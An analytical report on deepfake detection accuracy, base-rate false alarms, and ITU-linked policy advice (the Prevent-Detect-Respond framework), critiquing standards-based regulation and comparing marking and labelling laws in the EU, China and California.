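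ITU has two more projects on deepfake detection. *Security evaluation methodology for DeepFake detection model* covers images, audio and video, and has a target date of early 2028. *Technical Report on deepfake content detection in video services*, which deals with cable networks, had a target date of July 2026 but was apparently still on the agenda for a meeting that October.

A detector is usually a neural network trained on real and fake examples. It gives each new item a score, and the user chooses a threshold above which items count as fake. Researchers often report the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

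Detectors tend to do well on material that resembles their training data and much worse on what circulates online. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a survey, reports that a detector called DFDT scored about 0.99 on two controlled collections and about 0.80 on WildDeepfake, a collection of clips from the internet. Deepfake-Eval-2024, a set of deepfakes that people shared on social media in 2024, was harder. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), no commercial system reached 90 per cent accuracy on it, and open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUC, which would leave a detector that had scored near 1 no better than guessing.

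Detectors can also do worse on fakes from new generators. *DF26* (2026) tested two detectors that look for inconsistencies over time in a video. They scored 0.943 and 0.923 on an older benchmark, but 0.498 and 0.631 on a new set designed to test detectors on unfamiliar generators. Part of the drop may reflect a change of task, because the older benchmark consists of manipulated faces and the new one includes whole scenes generated from text or a still image. The drop still matters to a newsroom, which doesn't know in advance what kind of fake it has received.

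Poor image quality is another problem. *LOGER* (2026), which presents its own detector, reports how other systems scored on degraded images from a 2026 competition. Four previously released detectors scored between 0.49 and 0.74. General-purpose AI models without special training scored 0.43 (GPT-5.2), 0.44 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 0.56 (Gemini 3 Pro). Newer models have since replaced all three, so these figures don't show what current assistants can do.

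Buyers can't easily compare commercial tools either. *VendorBench-100* (2026) notes that the accuracy figures in Deepfake-Eval-2024 were well below the vendors' marketing claims. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested commercial tools on political deepfakes and found some notably weaker than others. The tools also had different rules about which files they accepted. If one tool rejects difficult files and another attempts them, their accuracy figures are based on different sets of files.

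Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a platform screens 10,000 items, 100 of them fake, with a detector that is right 90 per cent of the time on both real and fake items. The detector catches 90 of the fakes but also flags 990 of the 9,900 genuine items. Only 90 of the 1,080 flagged items, or about 8 per cent, are fake.

Now suppose fact-checkers run the same detector on 10,000 items they already find suspicious, half of which are fake. It flags 5,000 items, of which 4,500 are fake, so 90 per cent of its flags are correct, although the detector itself is no better than before. To make even half of its flags correct on the platform, the detector would have to clear about 99.1 per cent of genuine items while still catching 90 per cent of the fakes.

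A platform that removed flagged items automatically would therefore take down eleven genuine ones for every fake. CITP's *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026), from a Princeton University research centre, advises newsrooms not to treat verification tools as definitive classifiers of real and fake. That seems right, because a flag is a good reason to look for the original source but doesn't prove that an item is fake.

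An assessment standard such as H.VADS would be most useful if it required separate error rates for genuine and fake items. A useless product can still score well on a single accuracy figure. On this platform, a program that called everything genuine would be 99 per cent accurate but detect no fakes. The test files would also need to be replaced regularly as new generators appear. Standards take years to write, so it would make sense for the standard to set the test procedure and for a separate body to keep the files up to date.

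## The advice to governments and its place in AI governance

Buttle and Parokkil wrote the 2025 policy paper to help regulators decide whether to use standards in law, which the map of standards doesn't cover. They recommend that governments organise their measures under the Prevent-Detect-Respond (PDR) headings, refer to international standards in their rules, and consider certification for media authentication. They also suggest that governments join standards work and test new rules in controlled trials called regulatory sandboxes.

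### Prevent, detect, respond

The table condenses the framework.

| Part | Aim | Method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevent | Transparency | Labels and watermarks |
| Prevent | Traceability | Provenance tools |
| Prevent | Accountability | Risk assessments, so that enforcement starts with the worst abuse |
| Prevent | User education | Awareness campaigns |
| Detect | Finding manipulated content | Detection software |
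| Detect | Data privacy | Lawful data handling, with random manual review |
| Respond | Enforcement | Laws and penalties |
| Respond | Explainability | Tools that explain AI decisions, information about training data |
| Respond | Disputes | Ways to contest content, bans on platforms |

Buttle and Parokkil take the model from privacy and cybersecurity. Under privacy law, a company must design its systems to protect data, watch for breaches and report them, and it faces penalties if it fails. The comparison is weakest for detection. A company knows which databases it has to guard, but someone looking for deepfakes must judge material of unknown origin, using detectors that often fail on unfamiliar fakes. Buttle and Parokkil acknowledge a "back and forth war" with people who try to evade detectors, but they don't suggest an acceptable error rate.

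Parts of the framework seem to come from copyright enforcement. The awareness campaigns are meant to teach people about copyright law, and the bans are for sites that often host "infringing content". Unlike blocking a site that sells pirated films, blocking one where people post political videos, some of them fake, also cuts off genuine speech. The paper sets no threshold for a ban. It also states that governments are increasingly adopting PDR for media authenticity, but doesn't name one that has.

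### The checklists in an election campaign

The paper comes with seven documents for officials and companies, in a suggested order. Suppose an audio clip spreads ten days before a vote. In it, a candidate seems to admit to a secret plan to close hospitals, but the candidate says the clip is fake.

The election regulator should complete the initial checklist well in advance. It covers which types of content the rules apply to, which ministries to involve, whether measures are voluntary, what the penalties are and who can enforce them. While completing it, the regulator might discover that its powers cover paid political adverts but not clips posted by private individuals.

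The next step is a PDR plan for the election. The paper's template covers six tactics, including deepfakes, fake experts and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). For deepfakes, it recommends running awareness campaigns and preparing an incident response plan beforehand. Once a fake appears, officials should identify it quickly, rebut it on official channels, with evidence if possible, and use any available law to have it removed.

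The regulator then turns to a matrix of standards with three levels of assurance: foundational, medium and strong. Each level lists the same documents, and colours show which are essential and which only advised. The lists include H.MMAUTH and the IEEE test for watermarks, both unfinished in 2025, so nobody could yet have complied with every standard listed. The matrix covers provenance, trust and watermarking but has no standard for deepfake detection, which the regulator needs for a clip with no provenance record or known watermark.

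A longer checklist helps officials examine the clip itself, including who posted it, how old the account is and whether an earlier copy exists. For pictures, they compare the weather, street signs and number plates with the claimed time and place. These checks are sound, but they help less with audio. The checklist has headings for video and voice but no questions under either, although the paper's example of fabricated content is a fake recording of London's mayor, Sadiq Khan. The regulator would have to add its own questions, such as who was in the room and whether anyone has the original recording.

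Officials who are short of time can use a briefer general checklist. The watermarking checklist, which lists 11 suppliers, is mainly useful for buying a system, since it covers matters such as cost, licences and resistance to forgery. The last document, a guide to authentication techniques, gives the wrong number for JPEG Trust, ISO/IEC 19566, which a regulator could copy into a rule. The same paper elsewhere gives the correct number, ISO/IEC 21617-1.

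Suppose the officials find that the clip first appeared on a two-day-old account but can't tell whether the voice is synthetic. The checklists don't specify how sure officials need to be before calling the clip fake or asking a platform to remove it. If they act and are wrong, they suppress a genuine recording just before a vote.

The template advises governments to spread accurate messages through officials and trusted influencers, and ministers seeking re-election could use the same channels to dismiss a genuine, damaging recording as fake. Having an independent electoral body decide whether a recording is genuine, and publish its evidence, would reduce this risk. The PDR framework includes a way to contest content, but the election steps do not set a deadline or name a body to hear challenges.

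### The evidence behind the paper

ITU reports that the paper followed a study of regulation, policy and practice in 60 countries. The paper doesn't mention such a study, list 60 countries or explain how the authors chose or compared them. Its overview of national laws names 11 countries, and adding the EU's 27 members brings the total to 38. Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa share one entry that doesn't name a law. ITU may have been counting unpublished background research, but a reader can't check the figure against the paper.

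The EU's AI Act and China's 2023 rules are the clearest examples of laws that require companies to mark or label AI content. Many of the laws in the overview are about other subjects, such as privacy, child safety or cybercrime.

The paper also overstates some of its evidence. Buttle and Parokkil write that misinformation and disinformation are the top global risk in a World Economic Forum report, but the chart they reproduce from it lists them fourth, behind armed conflict, extreme weather and geoeconomic confrontation. A passage they quote later ranks them first only among short-term risks, which explains the difference. They also see "strong cross-domain consensus" in the overlap between a policy mapping exercise and a technical one. If both exercises took place within AMAS, as seems likely, the overlap is weak evidence of wider agreement.

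### The case for international standards

Buttle and Parokkil's main argument in the paper is that governments should build their rules on international standards and conformity assessment, meaning checks by testing, inspection, audit or certification. They reason that media cross borders, while laws and enforcement are mostly national. If countries share standards, software in one country can read a mark made in another. World trade rules also favour international standards. Conformity assessment then gives people grounds to rely on the results.

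A clip posted in one country can reach the rest of the world within minutes, but a national or regional law can also have effects abroad. The paper points out that the EU's data protection law applies outside the EU and has led other countries to consider similar laws. A large market can therefore change how companies behave without an international agreement. Small countries usually lack this influence, so they have more to gain from shared standards.

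Small and poor countries may also have trouble enforcing the standards they adopt. Buttle and Parokkil acknowledge that capacity varies widely, and answer that standards provide ready-made rules. This saves drafting work, but a regulator still needs laboratories, auditors and lawyers. The initial checklist includes a question about enforcement capacity but no advice for a regulator that has none. Such a regulator could accept certificates from abroad, and the mutual recognition that Buttle and Parokkil call for would make this easier, but the regulator would then depend on foreign bodies to check properly.

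A shared format lets software in another country decode a mark, but whether the software trusts the mark still depends on its trust list. The paper acknowledges part of this problem, noting that no system of digital identity is accepted globally.

Buttle and Parokkil's example of a successful shared standard is ISO 14971, on risk management for medical devices, which the United States, Europe and Japan have all adopted. Device makers have a strong reason to follow it, because regulators can keep unsafe products off the market. Forgers don't seek regulatory approval, and platforms can ignore a voluntary standard, as the labelling tests of 2025 suggest many do. Buttle and Parokkil answer that governments can make measures mandatory and refer to standards in regulations. That would work, but the obligation would then come from the law rather than from the standard.

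The paper also presents the separation of technical rules from "political cycles" as an advantage of standards, but it doesn't discuss the drawback. If a law automatically refers to the latest edition of a standard, a standards body decides what companies must do. If the law names a specific edition, legislators keep control, but the rule may soon be out of date.

The trade argument relies on the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which requires governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. A government that invented its own signing format for cameras might therefore have to justify it.

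However, the agreement covers goods, such as cameras. Online image generators and social networks are normally services, which come under a different WTO agreement. Buttle and Parokkil don't make this distinction, although much of the marking and labelling they want happens in online services. The 2024 WTO guidelines they recommend are also voluntary and let regulators choose among standards for conformity assessment. It is also unclear whether trade rules favour C2PA's format yet, because an industry coalition wrote it and ISO hasn't published its version.

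Conformity assessment can provide evidence about tools and procedures. A laboratory could sign test pictures with a camera, alter them and see whether the checking software detects the changes. An auditor could examine how a news agency protects its signing keys. But neither these checks nor a signature shows that a given photograph is not misleading.

The paper recommends a certification scheme for media authentication, with relevant tests, which is workable because it covers tools and procedures. It also recommends assessment frameworks for multimedia content that would include requirements on misinformation. To apply those requirements to an individual item, an assessor would have to judge whether the item was true, and the provenance and watermarking standards in the matrix provide no method for that.

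Buttle and Parokkil use the EU AI Act as their model, which requires high-risk AI systems to undergo conformity assessment before they go on the market, covering matters such as risk management, human oversight and accuracy. Buttle and Parokkil leave open whether generative AI and media authentication need something similar. They also note that the Act doesn't explicitly class deceptive deepfakes as high risk, so a generator wouldn't have to undergo the assessment merely because it can make them.

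### Marking and labelling laws

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate or manipulate synthetic content to mark the output in a machine-readable form. According to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), the article has applied since 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty. That grace period has only just ended, so it is too early to judge the duty's effect. There are exceptions for standard editing and for authorised law enforcement. A recital to the Act lists suitable techniques, including watermarks, metadata and fingerprints, without requiring any particular one.

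The European Commission published guidelines on the article in July 2026, and a new code of practice gives more detail on marking. Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (2026) credits the code with sensible answers to several open questions, but stresses that detecting synthetic content poses different problems for disinformation, scams and content moderation. A machine-readable mark may help a platform that scans uploads, but it doesn't help someone who gets a call from a cloned voice on a phone that doesn't check for marks.

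China's 2023 rules required platforms to label AI-generated content. More detailed measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata, and platforms have to check uploads for the hidden labels. A compulsory national standard sets out how to apply the labels. Buttle and Parokkil suggest that governments can make standards binding, and China has done this with a standard it wrote itself.

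California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers of generative AI to embed hidden disclosures in their output and offer a free detection tool. An October 2025 amendment moved the Act's start date to 2 August 2026. The amendment also requires large platforms to detect provenance data and show it to users from 2027, and camera makers to offer such data as an option from 2028. The platform requirement directly addresses the problem of provenance records that never reach the viewer.

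The federal government may resist state laws like this one. A December 2025 executive order directs agencies to examine or challenge state AI laws that they consider obstructive. As Legal 500 explains, such an order doesn't itself override state law, because doing so ordinarily takes an act of Congress.

AMAS had little chance to influence most of these texts. EU governments gave final approval to the AI Act ten days before the workshop that created the collaboration, and China's measures and California's original Act predate the collaboration's first papers. California's amendment and the EU's code and guidelines came later. When Sala announced the new papers in July 2026, she didn't name any law, code or regulator that had used AMAS's work.

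The standards on the map have a better chance of entering the law. California's amendment refers to provenance data that follows widely adopted specifications from an established standards body, without naming one. C2PA's format is the obvious candidate. Publication as ISO 22144 would strengthen the case for it, because ISO is indisputably an established standards body.

### Links to the United Nations and the Seoul summit

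Sala wrote in 2025 that the collaboration's work helps meet the objectives of the Global Digital Compact, a UN framework for making AI and other technologies benefit everyone. The General Assembly adopted the compact in September 2024, about four months after the founding workshop, so AMAS didn't originate from it. The two share aims, but this gives the collaboration no authority over governments.

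ITU also planned to share updates on the authenticity work at the International AI Standards Summit in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025. Security World Market's *Underscoring the power of standards in AI governance* described the two 2025 papers as groundwork for that meeting. ITU planned discussion and coordination there, and mentioned no vote on the papers.

### Convergence and media literacy

Sala writes that the policy paper of July 2026 shows where legal and policy approaches are "beginning to converge", but her announcement doesn't identify those areas. The rules in the EU, China and California all require the provider of a generator to put a machine-readable mark in its output, but they differ on what platforms must do and on who defines the format. A company that operates in all three places may therefore need several kinds of mark. The Policy-as-Code team has proposed a compliance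 passport to deal with such differences.

Sala also argues that media literacy should be a "formal cornerstone" of AI and deepfake legislation. She reasons that labels and watermarks only help people who understand them, and that teaching people to question what they see protects free expression better than enforcement and takedowns alone. The first point is convincing because people can easily misread a provenance badge.

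But literacy can also become an excuse for leaving the work to the public. According to ITU, participants in the 2024 workshop wanted labelling laws to spare consumers this burden. Promoting literacy is compatible with that aim if it adds to companies' duties and doesn't replace them. Sala presents literacy as a complement to technical tools, but doesn't say what a literacy clause would require. A law could oblige schools to teach verification, or platforms to explain their labels. Regulators could fairly easily test whether those explanations work by asking users what they think a label means.
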